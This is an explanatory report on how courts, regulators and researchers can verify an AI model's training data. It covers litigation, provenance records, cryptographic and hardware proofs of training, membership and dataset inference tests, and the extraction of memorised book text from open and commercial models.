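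The documents gave the judge more detail than any test could have. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, bought and scanned millions of printed ones, and selected books from this library to train on. The judge held that the training was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

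The settlement covers roughly 480,000 works, which the parties identified from files in the pirate collections. A book's presence on that list shows that Anthropic downloaded it, but not whether Anthropic trained on it, which the settlement did not need to establish. The list also doesn't reliably show which countries' books Anthropic had, because it includes only books registered on time with the U.S. Copyright Office. An Irish novel without that registration could be in Anthropic's files but missing from the list.

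In court, where a model was trained can matter more than whether particular data was in its training set. During the 2025 trial of its London case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Evidence that Getty's photographs were in the dataset could not establish where the training happened.

Inspection can be slow even when a developer agrees to it. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company let the newspaper's experts search its training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. The experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of their results, and part of the work had to be redone.

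*Bartz* was an easier case than many because the company did not dispute the central facts. Ertan and colleagues expect future defendants to admit less, and argue that membership inference can't make up for missing admissions by itself, since a developer can paraphrase a text before training on it. Access to records helps because a developer that paraphrases millions of articles needs software to do it and somewhere to keep the results, and a search of its files can find both. If the files are missing, the court has to decide what to infer, and some proposals would have it presume that the developer used the work.

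### Dataset documentation and signed credentials

Good records make verification easier, but many records are poor from the start. Researchers have proposed standard forms for documenting datasets and models since 2018. The usual form for a model is a model card, a page that describes how the model was built and what it is for. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis that found model cards for only 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

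The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, reconstructs missing provenance records by hand. In the audit of more than 1,800 text datasets mentioned above, the group traced datasets back from 44 popular collections and, as MIT Sloan reports, found that websites hosting the datasets often gave the wrong licence, with error rates above 50%. With lawyers' help, the group cut the share of datasets without a specified licence from over 70% to 30%. It also built a free tool that lets developers filter datasets by licence and print a summary of each one's creators and sources.

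The initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets made by organisations in 67 countries. It found that the balance between countries and between languages had not improved significantly since 2013, and that records tend to lose information as data moves from website to dataset. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in the widely used ones came from sources that restrict commercial use. Country of origin can be lost in the same way, especially since nobody was obliged to record it.

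Signed credentials make later changes to a record detectable. C2PA, an industry coalition best known for labelling AI-generated images, describes how to apply its system to training data in *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The dataset's owner computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the dataset's contents that changes if even one letter changes. The owner puts the hash in a small file with other details and signs the file with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the dataset can later recompute the hash and confirm that the data have not changed since the signing.

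A model can have a credential too, with its training datasets listed as "ingredients". C2PA recommends that developers also sign checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Each checkpoint's ingredients would be the previous checkpoint and the data used since then, so an auditor could follow the chain back from the finished model to the start of training. In this guidance, C2PA does not ask for the data's country of origin, so the chain would include it only if whoever collected the data had added it.

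None of these records proves that a developer listed all of its training data. Suppose a developer signs a list of datasets with no Irish newspapers in it, then adds a folder of Irish newspapers to the training run. Every signature is still valid, because the listed datasets have not changed. The finished model's credential is also valid, because its signature only proves who made the list. An honest developer could publish identical records, so an auditor would have to examine the training itself to tell the two developers apart.

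### Re-running part of the training

The obvious check is to retrain the model on the recorded data and see whether it produces the same weights. This costs as much as the original training, which is many millions of dollars for a leading model. It may also fail even if the records are accurate, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and these tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps until the weights no longer match.

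Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids both problems by checking only short stretches of training. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and logs the data and settings used at each step. Afterwards, the verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and re-runs the logged steps. An interval passes if the result is close enough to the next saved checkpoint. The verifier has to allow some tolerance because of the rounding differences, but later researchers used that tolerance to forge logs that pass.

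*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) extended the idea to "proof-of-training-data". The developer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the training code and the checkpoints. It must also generate the starting weights from a random number that it committed to in advance. Otherwise it could start from a model already trained on undisclosed data and log only the later training.

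They also found a check that takes little compute and doesn't require re-running any training. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier can therefore test whether the checkpoint at the end of an interval has this advantage on the data logged for that interval. If it doesn't, the developer probably never trained the model on those data.

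This is good at catching a developer who claims to have used data it didn't use, for example to hide how little licensed material went in. A developer who falsely claims "no Irish data" would instead use data that it leaves out of the log. The verifier can't check the model's predictions on articles it doesn't know about, so it has to re-run the training steps and see whether the weights come out differently. But a small amount of extra text may shift the weights by less than the tolerance for rounding.

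More recent work has tried to remove that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) had the trainer record how it rounded borderline numbers so the verifier could round them the same way. Three types of graphics chip then produced identical weights for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but the verifier still had to repeat the entire training run. With the certificates in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses*, the verifier needs to replay only about 1% of the steps.

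Replaying a sample leaves a gap that is easy to calculate. Suppose the verifier picks each step with probability *q*, and any step with undisclosed data fails when replayed. If the developer slipped such data into *n* steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

In the OLMo training stage described earlier, each step used about two million tokens, enough for 2,000 articles of 1,000 tokens. A cheat would do best to pack the hidden articles into as few steps as possible:

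| Steps filled with hidden data | Articles | Chance of detection at 1% replay | At 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 20,000 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 200,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 600,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

So a 1% replay would probably expose a developer who secretly trained on a large national archive, but it would usually miss one who added a year of a single newspaper. To confirm that no data from a country was used, the verifier would need to replay nearly all of the training run.

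### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

A zero-knowledge proof can cover every training step without the verifier rerunning the training. The developer publishes a hash of the dataset, then produces a proof that training on exactly that data, with the stated settings, leads to the finished weights. The verifier can check the proof quickly without seeing the data or the weights, which would suit a developer worried about trade secrets. Faking the proof would require breaking its cryptography.

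A cryptographic proof of training takes a long time to produce. Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, with only 16 images in each step. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds. At that rate, proving as many steps as the OLMo stage had would take about 250 days, even for a model a hundred times smaller than OLMo. An earlier system, zkDL, needed less than a second per step for a simpler network of similar size, so 15 minutes is not a hard limit. But even the fastest systems are far from handling commercial language models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights.

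*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) makes proofs practical for language models by tying a model's answers to a commitment to the model and to a dataset that an authority has certified, instead of proving each training step. This could suit a hospital that wants assurance that a model used approved medical data. It is much less useful to someone who suspects the model was also trained on other data, because ruling that out requires an account of every step.

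With secure hardware, the verifier relies on the chip's record of what it ran. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the program and the data it loads, then signs a report with a key the manufacturer installed. If the program accepts only data whose hashes are on a published list, and the report covers the whole run, no other data can have entered. C2PA's guidance allows for adding such a report to a model's credential.

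*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) did this on Intel processors, with a signed statement linking the dataset, the training settings and the finished model. The tests used small models, whereas training a leading language model takes thousands of graphics chips, and the protection would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. Nvidia's recent chips have a protected mode that slows ordinary use of a model only slightly, so speed is less of an obstacle than for cryptographic proofs.

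Trust is a bigger problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to spy on a server's memory. They extracted the signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and showed that an attacker could also defeat the protected mode on Nvidia's chips. The attack requires physical access to the server. That reassures a customer who rents a machine in somebody else's data centre, but not a regulator checking a developer that owns the data centre.

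| Method | Largest model trained to show it | Main cost | What the verifier must trust | Can it rule out undisclosed data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Image classifier, about 24 million weights | Saved checkpoints and partial re-runs | That nobody exploited the tolerance | No |
| Proof-of-training-data | GPT-2, 124 million | Saved checkpoints and access to all the data | That skipped intervals were honest | Only large amounts |
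| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | That skipped steps were honest | Only large amounts |
| Cryptographic proof of every step | Image classifier, 10 million | From a second to 15 minutes per step | The cryptography | Yes, within the run |
| Attested hardware | Small models | Special chips and some lost speed | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the server | Yes, within the run, if the chip is secure |

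All of these methods require the developer to start before or during training. A company that kept no checkpoints from a 2024 training run can't produce them now, so a regulator asking about that model has to rely on whatever documents survive and on tests of the model itself.

### Data that arrives through another model

Proof of what data was used within a training run may not reveal every country whose data shaped the model, because many developers train on text written by other models. Suppose a developer in Canada uses a secure chip to prove that it trained a model only on 50 billion tokens of synthetic text, all generated in Toronto. If the model that wrote the text had trained on Irish newspapers, those newspapers may have shaped the new model through distillation, even if the proof is flawless. An auditor would then need the records of the older model, and of any model that had supplied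 data to that one.

The EU's form does cover this case. A provider that trains on another model's outputs must name that model and link to its summary if one is available. How much this helps an auditor depends on whether that summary exists. GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, is one of the 46 models on the AI Accountability Lab's list without a summary. A developer could generate its entire training set with GPT-OSS and fill in its own form correctly, and an auditor looking for Irish data would find GPT-OSS named but nothing about the data it was trained on.

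## Testing whether a document or a collection was used

If a developer's records are missing or untrusted, a checker can still test the model with membership inference. For a single document, the result is usually too weak to support an accusation. Dataset inference pools weak signals from many documents and can be far more reliable, but it needs a set of very similar documents that the developer did not use, which is hard to find for a country's data.

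### How a test scores a document

Most membership tests need token probabilities. The checker runs the document through the model, notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms. For a document *d* with *T* tokens, the score is

L(*d*) = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_T) / *T*.

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three tokens in the Cork planning report. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, so the average is −1.54. The closer this average is to zero, the more predictable the text was for the model.

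The checker subtracts the reference model's score for the same text to correct for how predictable the text is. If the reference model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.19 and 0.09, its score is −1.59 and the difference is 0.05, which means the suspect model's probabilities are about 5% higher on average.

A checker usually sets the threshold by scoring other documents that the developer did not use. For a 1% false-positive rate, the checker picks the score that only 1% of these documents exceed. If they differ from the suspect document in some other way, the real false-positive rate could be very different.

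Checkers without a reference model have to estimate predictability in other ways. One test compares the score with the text's compressed file size, because repetitive text compresses well. Another, called Min-K%, averages the scores of only the least likely tokens in the document, which keeps stock phrases from dominating the result.

Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so some tests use only the text a model produces. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one for collections. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes another, which tests whether a model trained on information about a particular person or organisation. Its AUC for people reached 0.97. Such a test could help someone worried about their privacy, but it does not identify the source of the information. For example, a model could have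 learned about an Irish politician entirely from American newspapers.

### Why early results looked so good

To measure how well a test works, researchers need some documents that a model was trained on and some that it wasn't. The easiest way to get both is to sort documents by date. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark from 2023, treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as used and text from after 2023 as unused. But a test can do well on this benchmark just by distinguishing old text from new.

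Maini, Jia and colleagues showed that this was happening in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). They worked with Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. They replaced WikiMIA's old articles with Wikipedia text that the Pile's creators had kept out of the training data. The model had then trained on neither set, so a sound test would have had an AUC of about 0.5, but Min-K% had an AUC of 0.7. When they tested it on Wikipedia text from a single period, some used in training and some not, its AUC fell to about 0.5.

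Later benchmarks match the two sets more carefully. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched them on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and ran 18 tests on versions of OLMo 2 with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The best tests, including the simple compression method from 2021, had an average AUC of 0.68. Some of the texts were maths exercises from purpose-built datasets, which are unusually easy to detect and raised that average. Among the better tests, the average AUC was 0.86 on those exercises and 0.59 on everything else.

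When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the sets, the AUC of individual tests changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, one test's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31, so a court has no standard correction to apply to a badly matched comparison.

Differences between countries cause the same problem as differences in date. Irish newspapers mention different places, politicians and sports from British ones, so a test that compares Irish articles with British ones may only detect which articles are Irish.

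To look for this error, Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the two sets by their words alone, without access to the language model. It did no better than chance on their matched sets. If such a classifier can separate a claimant's "used" articles from the "unused" ones, the membership test may be picking up the same differences in wording.

### An experiment with a twin model

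Banaei and colleagues solved the matching problem by choosing at random which documents a model would train on. They collected mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and arranged them in 7,814 pairs. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable for the model before training. The researchers then randomly picked one document from each pair for the training data.

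They then re-ran a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, using the Allen Institute's data in its original order but replacing about 0.2% of the chunks with the chosen documents. The institute had already released a model from the original run. That model was trained on the same data apart from the replacements, so it was an almost ideal reference model.

The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once. To check that the documents were new, the team searched all the earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. The new model's score gain over the twin was, on average, 0.0221 larger for inserted documents than for their partners, so including a document made its tokens about 2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

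So a single exposure leaves a measurable trace. But the difference within a pair varied a lot, and its standard deviation, 0.0309, was larger than the average effect. Many documents the model never trained on gained more than documents it did train on. This explains why, as mentioned earlier, the test detected only 3.8% of used documents at a 1% false-positive rate. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it detected about one in 500.

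Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random noise raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each document type raised it to 31.4%, though this requires matched unused documents of every type. With separate thresholds but without the noise adjustment, the test caught 52% of the Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of the full-length scientific papers. The experiment did not include newspapers. Match reports and weather forecasts might be easier to detect, like the posts, and long features harder, like the papers.

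### From one document to a collection

The variation between documents matters less when a checker averages over many of them. The number of pairs required depends on *d*, the average effect divided by its standard deviation, which was 0.71 in this experiment. Suppose the checker accepts a 5% chance of flagging an unused collection and wants an 80% chance of detecting a used one. Statisticians call that second figure the test's power. The number of pairs is then approximately

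*n* = ((1.64 + 0.84) / *d*)² = (2.48 / 0.71)² ≈ 12.2,

which rounds up to 13. A court might consider a 5% risk of a false accusation too high. Lowering it to 1% changes the 1.64 to 2.33 and requires 20 pairs, and lowering it to 0.1% requires 31. Even the strictest of these tests needs only a few dozen articles, if the checker has equally good pairs and an equally good reference model.

The reference model makes a large difference, as the results from Banaei and colleagues show:

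| Reference model | AUC for one document | Used documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The published checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None | 0.519 | 1.4% | Not reported |

Nobody outside such an experiment has an exact twin, but the model trained in a different order worked nearly as well. Someone investigating an open model could train a model like that by following the published recipe. For a closed commercial model, even an earlier checkpoint is usually unavailable.

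Repetition makes documents easier to detect. The team inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy. A news agency report that appears on forty websites may therefore be fairly easy to detect, but the result would not show which website or country the developer copied it from.

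A document's trace fades as training continues. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. But training software makes smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, so documents inserted late had a smaller effect to begin with. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable.

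Developers then train a model further to follow instructions and answer questions well. Banaei and colleagues put both twins through the official version of this post-training, and 89% of the average effect remained. The AUC for a single document fell from 0.767 to 0.697. At least with this recipe, turning a model into a chatbot does not remove the evidence.

The experiment has limits. OLMo 2 1B is small, and the team did not repeat the previous stage of its training, which covered 4 trillion tokens. They also placed each document at the start of a chunk, which probably made it easier to detect. In normal training, documents often begin in the middle of a chunk. Larger models may be slightly easier to test. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the average AUC of the tests that needed no labelled examples rose from 0.56 for the smallest OLMo 2 model to 0.61 for the largest.

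The main reason for caution is the side effect described earlier, which raises the scores of scientific papers that the model never trained on. This increase largely cancels out in the paired comparison, because it affects both papers in a pair. To see what happens without pairs, the team compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never trained on with unused Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly reported the papers as used in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not help, because a consistent difference between two kinds of text does not average out.

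### Whether the result could convince a court

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference cannot prove to a third party that a model trained on a document, because a claimant cannot retrain the model without the document to measure the false-positive rate. Estimating that rate from other unused documents can fail even when they closely resemble the disputed one. Suppose chance variation in training would give the disputed article a high score half the time even if the model never trained on it, while all other unused articles always get low scores. Testing the other articles would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, although the rate for the disputed article is 50%.

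The experiment with the twins suggests that chance variation of this kind is usually small. The Allen Institute had released another run of the same training stage with the data in a different order. The two runs' scores on documents that neither had trained on differed by 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. According to Banaei and colleagues, this variation accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the difference within pairs. But both runs started from the same checkpoint, so two models trained separately from the beginning might differ more.

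The experiment also avoided the need for repeated training, because coin flips determined which document in each pair was inserted. If training on a document had no effect, the inserted document would be equally likely to gain more or less than its partner. With 13 pairs, it would gain more in at least ten only 4.6% of the time, and this false-positive rate is the same for any model.

This does not refute Zhang and colleagues. They accept tests that use text chosen at random before training, such as planted strings called canaries, as well as the extraction of long passages. Their objection applies to ordinary documents, which were not chosen at random. For example, a newspaper that put all its articles online has no randomly withheld articles to compare them with.

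A court or regulator with power over the developer could also order it to provide an earlier checkpoint, or to re-run a late stage of training without the disputed articles. Banaei and colleagues re-ran their stage on 16 graphics chips, but doing the same for a leading commercial model would cost far more. The developer would also have to supply its training data for the re-run, and searching that data for the articles would be easier than re-training the model.

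### Dataset inference without coin flips

Maini and colleagues proposed their method for a writer or publisher who has many texts and wants to know whether a model trained on them. The claimant supplies the suspect texts and a second set of similar texts that the developer could not have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split each set into two halves.
2. Calculate 52 different membership scores for every text in the first half of each set.
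3. Use those results to find the combination of scores that best separates suspect texts from unseen ones.
4. Apply that combination to the remaining halves, and test whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the unseen texts do.

Finding the combination on one half and testing it on the other prevents testers from mistaking a chance pattern for a real difference. Step 3 is needed because no single score works on every kind of text.

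In 2024, Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia with 20 parts of the Pile, such as Wikipedia, court opinions and European Parliament debates. Using 1,000 texts from each part, it detected that Pythia had been trained on all 20, with p-values below 0.1. It produced no false positives when they compared unused texts with other unused texts.

But the Pile's creators had already separated each part into training texts and unseen texts of the same kind, which made the two groups as comparable as a random split would. A publisher's printed version and its drafts are less comparable. An editor chose which version to print, so it is probably more polished than the others, and other websites may have quoted it but not the drafts.

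*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) found that even small mismatches between the tested documents and the comparison set can cause false positives. In one comparison, neither set of blog posts had been used to train the model, but the difference in their topics was enough to cause a significant rate of false positives. The paper warns that a dishonest author could supply a mismatched comparison set to frame a developer.

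Their solution was to have a language model write the comparison texts and then correct for the remaining differences. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, later tested both methods on Pythia models of four sizes, with 2,000 texts from each of four parts of the Pile. The original method was right in 28 of 32 cases. Its four errors were all on general web pages, where it failed to detect the used texts at every model size. The version with machine-written texts detected none of the 16 used sets and wrongly flagged one unused set at all four sizes. The original method may have done better than it would in practice, because it had the Pile's ready-made comparison sets.

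Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models trained for Polish and for medicine, with less stable results. Three methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%. They conclude that good records of the training data remain the most reliable evidence and that these tests should only supplement those records.

### A test for a national news archive

Suppose a library in Dublin holds the web archives of fifty Irish newspapers and wants to know whether a commercial model was trained on them. It would first have to define the collection, leaving out news agency reports and articles that other sites quoted at length, since the model could have learned them elsewhere. The library would also need token probabilities from the model, or an order requiring the developer to provide them.

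Then it needs articles that the developer did not use but that resemble the archive in every other respect. They should come from the same newspapers and weeks, cover similar subjects and have similar lengths. Each obvious source of such articles has a problem:

| Possible comparison set | Problem |
|---|---|
| Articles published after training ended | They mention new events and people |
| Articles from just before and just after the stated end of training | The stated date may be wrong, or the crawler may have visited the newspapers a year earlier |
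| Unpublished drafts | They are less polished, and newspapers may not keep many |
| Articles that appeared only in print | They may cover different subjects, and scanning introduces errors |
| Articles behind a paywall | The developer may have licensed them or found copies |
| British articles from the same weeks | They mention different places and people, and the developer may have used them too |
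| Articles written by a language model | They differ from human writing in ways that are hard to correct for |

A difference in file format alone can make a comparison misleading. In one part of their experiment, Banaei and colleagues compared scientific papers in their original LaTeX typesetting code with other papers converted from PDF files. The twin had trained on neither set, yet its scores separated them with an AUC of 0.84. Comparing web articles with scans of printed ones could produce a similar false signal.

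Suitable comparison texts are harder to find when the claim is broader. To test one Cork newspaper, the library might use articles from a neighbouring paper that blocked all crawlers. To test "Irish data" in general, it would need Irish texts that the developer did not use, but the developer might have used any Irish text on the web. The texts that it certainly did not use, such as private letters or internal company reports, are unlike most of what is on the web.

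A newspaper can solve this for future models by creating the comparison set in advance. It could commission short articles in similar pairs, such as two recipes or two gardening columns, flip a coin to decide which of each pair to put online, and keep the other on a computer with no internet connection. Recipes are a good choice because other sites are less likely to discuss them than a political scandal. Someone may still copy them, so the newspaper would have to exclude any it later finds elsewhere.

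The number of pairs depends on how many of the published articles the developer used. If it used only half of them, the average effect is half as large, and the newspaper needs four times as many pairs. If it used a tenth, it needs a hundred times as many. Assuming that the scores vary as much as they did in the OLMo experiment, the numbers for 80% power at the 5% level are:

| Share of the published articles used | With a closely matched reference model | With an earlier checkpoint |
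|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 87 |
| Half | 56 | 348 |
| A tenth | 1,400 | 8,700 |

A newspaper could produce 348 pairs in a year by holding back about one short article a day. It would need more pairs with a worse reference model, which may be all it has when testing a closed commercial model.

The library or newspaper should fix the threshold and the list of articles before looking at the result, because someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find a low p-value. It should also run the same test on an older model whose training ended before any of the articles appeared. A positive result for that model would mean the comparison is flawed.

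A convincing positive result would show that the model had trained on the newspaper's text or on close copies of it, which would disprove a claim of "no Irish data". It would not identify which articles the developer used, so a resident of Cork could not learn from it whether the model had trained on a report that named her. It also would not show what share of the training data was Irish.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the effect may have been too small for the test to detect. These signals also weaken when a developer rewrites text before training on it, as Ertan and colleagues found with paraphrases that kept the original meaning. A developer that wants to show it did not use the archive needs a test designed for that purpose.

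### Testing that a collection was not used

The test of non-use described earlier, which Shetty and colleagues published in March 2026, compares how models rank a collection's documents by difficulty. It works because models that have not trained on the collection tend to rank the documents in a similar order, and training on the collection disturbs that order. In one example, the researchers compared two Pythia models on Wikipedia pages that neither had trained on. The correlation between the models' rankings was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It fell to 0.25 after the smaller model had trained on the pages and 6 billion tokens of other text.

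A low correlation can have other causes, such as a difference in size between the models, so the full test also involves training a copy of the reference model on the collection. The test estimates a p-value by repeatedly drawing random samples of the documents and counting how often the suspect model's ranking is at least as close to the copy's as to the original reference model's.

Here the null hypothesis is that the model trained on the collection, so a low p-value is evidence that it did not, which favours the developer. Shetty and colleagues tested four Pythia models that had not trained on any of eight collections, and all 32 p-values were 0.0002 or less. For the model that had trained on all eight, the p-values ranged from 0.113 to 1, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. About 150 documents were enough for a stable result, far fewer than a newspaper archive contains. The test also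 needs no separate set of unused articles, which removes the main obstacle in the Irish example.

The test's result depends heavily on the reference model. Shetty and colleagues tested four used collections with two smaller reference models. With each model, the test wrongly indicated that three of the four had not been used, in one case with a p-value of 0.0004. The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of documents but not for an unsuitable reference model, so it can be very low even when the answer is wrong.

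The result also depends on how the team balanced the copy's training on the collection against its imitation of the suspect model. With too little weight on imitation, the test wrongly cleared a model that had trained on the Wikipedia pages. The team could choose a safe setting because they already knew whether the model had trained on those pages.

For a commercial model, a court could ask the developer to run the same test, with the same reference model and settings, on similar collections that it admits using. If the test wrongly indicates that any of those collections were not used, its result for the Irish archive is very weak evidence. The reference model must also predate the articles, so the test is mostly limited to articles published since capable open models became available. There may be no suitable reference model for the newspapers' older articles.

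## Extracted text and planted marks as proof

Ordinary membership tests need comparison texts or reference models that are hard to find. Without them, nobody can tell how often the tests wrongly indicate that a developer used the data. A checker can avoid this problem by getting the model to reproduce a passage too long to have plausibly matched by chance. Alternatively, the data's owner can plant a random mark in the data before publishing it, then later calculate how likely the model's response to that mark would be if the developer had never used the data.

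### Why length matters

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it produces a passage is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. Suppose a passage is so predictable that a model never trained on it still gives every correct token a probability of 90%. The model would produce a given run of 50 tokens (about 38 words) 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of the time, and a run of 100 tokens 0.003% of the time. Ordinary prose is much less predictable. At 50% per token, the chance of getting 50 tokens right is about one in a quadrillion.

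Zhang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rough bound. If a claimant tries *P* prompts, and *U* different passages would be about equally plausible as answers, the false-positive rate is at most about *P*/*U*. With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible passages, the bound is about one in a million. Nobody can count the plausible passages exactly, but the formula helps explain which extractions to distrust. Extracting "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4" proves nothing because it is almost the only sensible continuation, and extracting a text that the prompt contained also proves nothing. A claimant who tries enough prompts may eventually get almost any short text.

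Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this last problem in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. An automated search found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, produce the line. The same kind of search found a prompt that produced a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

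Their remedy is to run the same procedure on comparable passages that the model cannot have trained on. If *c* of *N* such passages score at least as high as the disputed one, the p-value is

(*c* + 1) / (*N* + 1).

If all 999 comparison passages score lower, the false-hit rate is 1 in 1,000. This rate applies to each passage tested, so a claimant who tests thousands should expect some false hits.

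The comparison makes a large difference for short passages. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of 10-token endings from its training data. It also completed 1.84% of endings from comparable text it wasn't trained on, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were probably good guesses.

Longer passages are much harder to guess. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger Meta model, with similar text outside it. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model gave it a probability above a threshold, which ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. Nobody could run a model often enough to see it write a passage with a probability that low, but a checker with access to token probabilities can calculate it directly. The thresholds are only as reliable as the match between the two texts, and a comparison with a single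 document does not give a false-positive rate. A court could have more confidence in a passage that the model readily writes out, because a slightly mismatched comparison would not change the conclusion.

### What researchers have recovered from books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* covers 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of almost 200,000 titles that several developers had trained on. The team counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly. By this measure, they could extract about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B in pieces. They also got the model to generate a nearly exact copy of the entire book.

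For most of the 200 books, however, the team could extract less than 2% of the text from Llama 3.1 70B. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, the figure was below 0.4% for every model. Results for the same book also differed between models of similar size. The team extracted about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but 5.8% from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek V1 67B.

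These figures depend on what counts as a match. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found substantially more memorisation when it allowed small differences from the original text.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they do not simply continue a text, and many have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted works. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words. Their best results for the same Harry Potter book were:

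| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The developers have since released newer models than those in the table. The team used different settings for each model it tested, so the table does not rank them by how much they memorised. GPT-4.1, for instance, refused to continue after the first chapter, so it is unclear how much more of the book it could have produced.

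The length of an extracted passage matters more than its share of the book for proving that the text was in the training data. The 4% extracted from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words, and a single passage of 821 words is very hard to explain unless the model trained on that text. The share matters more when a court has to decide how much of a work the model contains.

Most of the team's attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. The team extracted nothing from *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, with any of the four models. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the attempt failed on all four models, as expected. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the characters and events of *A Game of Thrones*, but no passage matched the text closely enough to count as extracted.

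### Where the model found the text

Even a perfect extraction may not show that the developer used the claimant's copy. The 2025 experiments on open models included Microsoft's Phi-4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The researchers found that it could still reproduce four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, all of them widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that appear all over the web.

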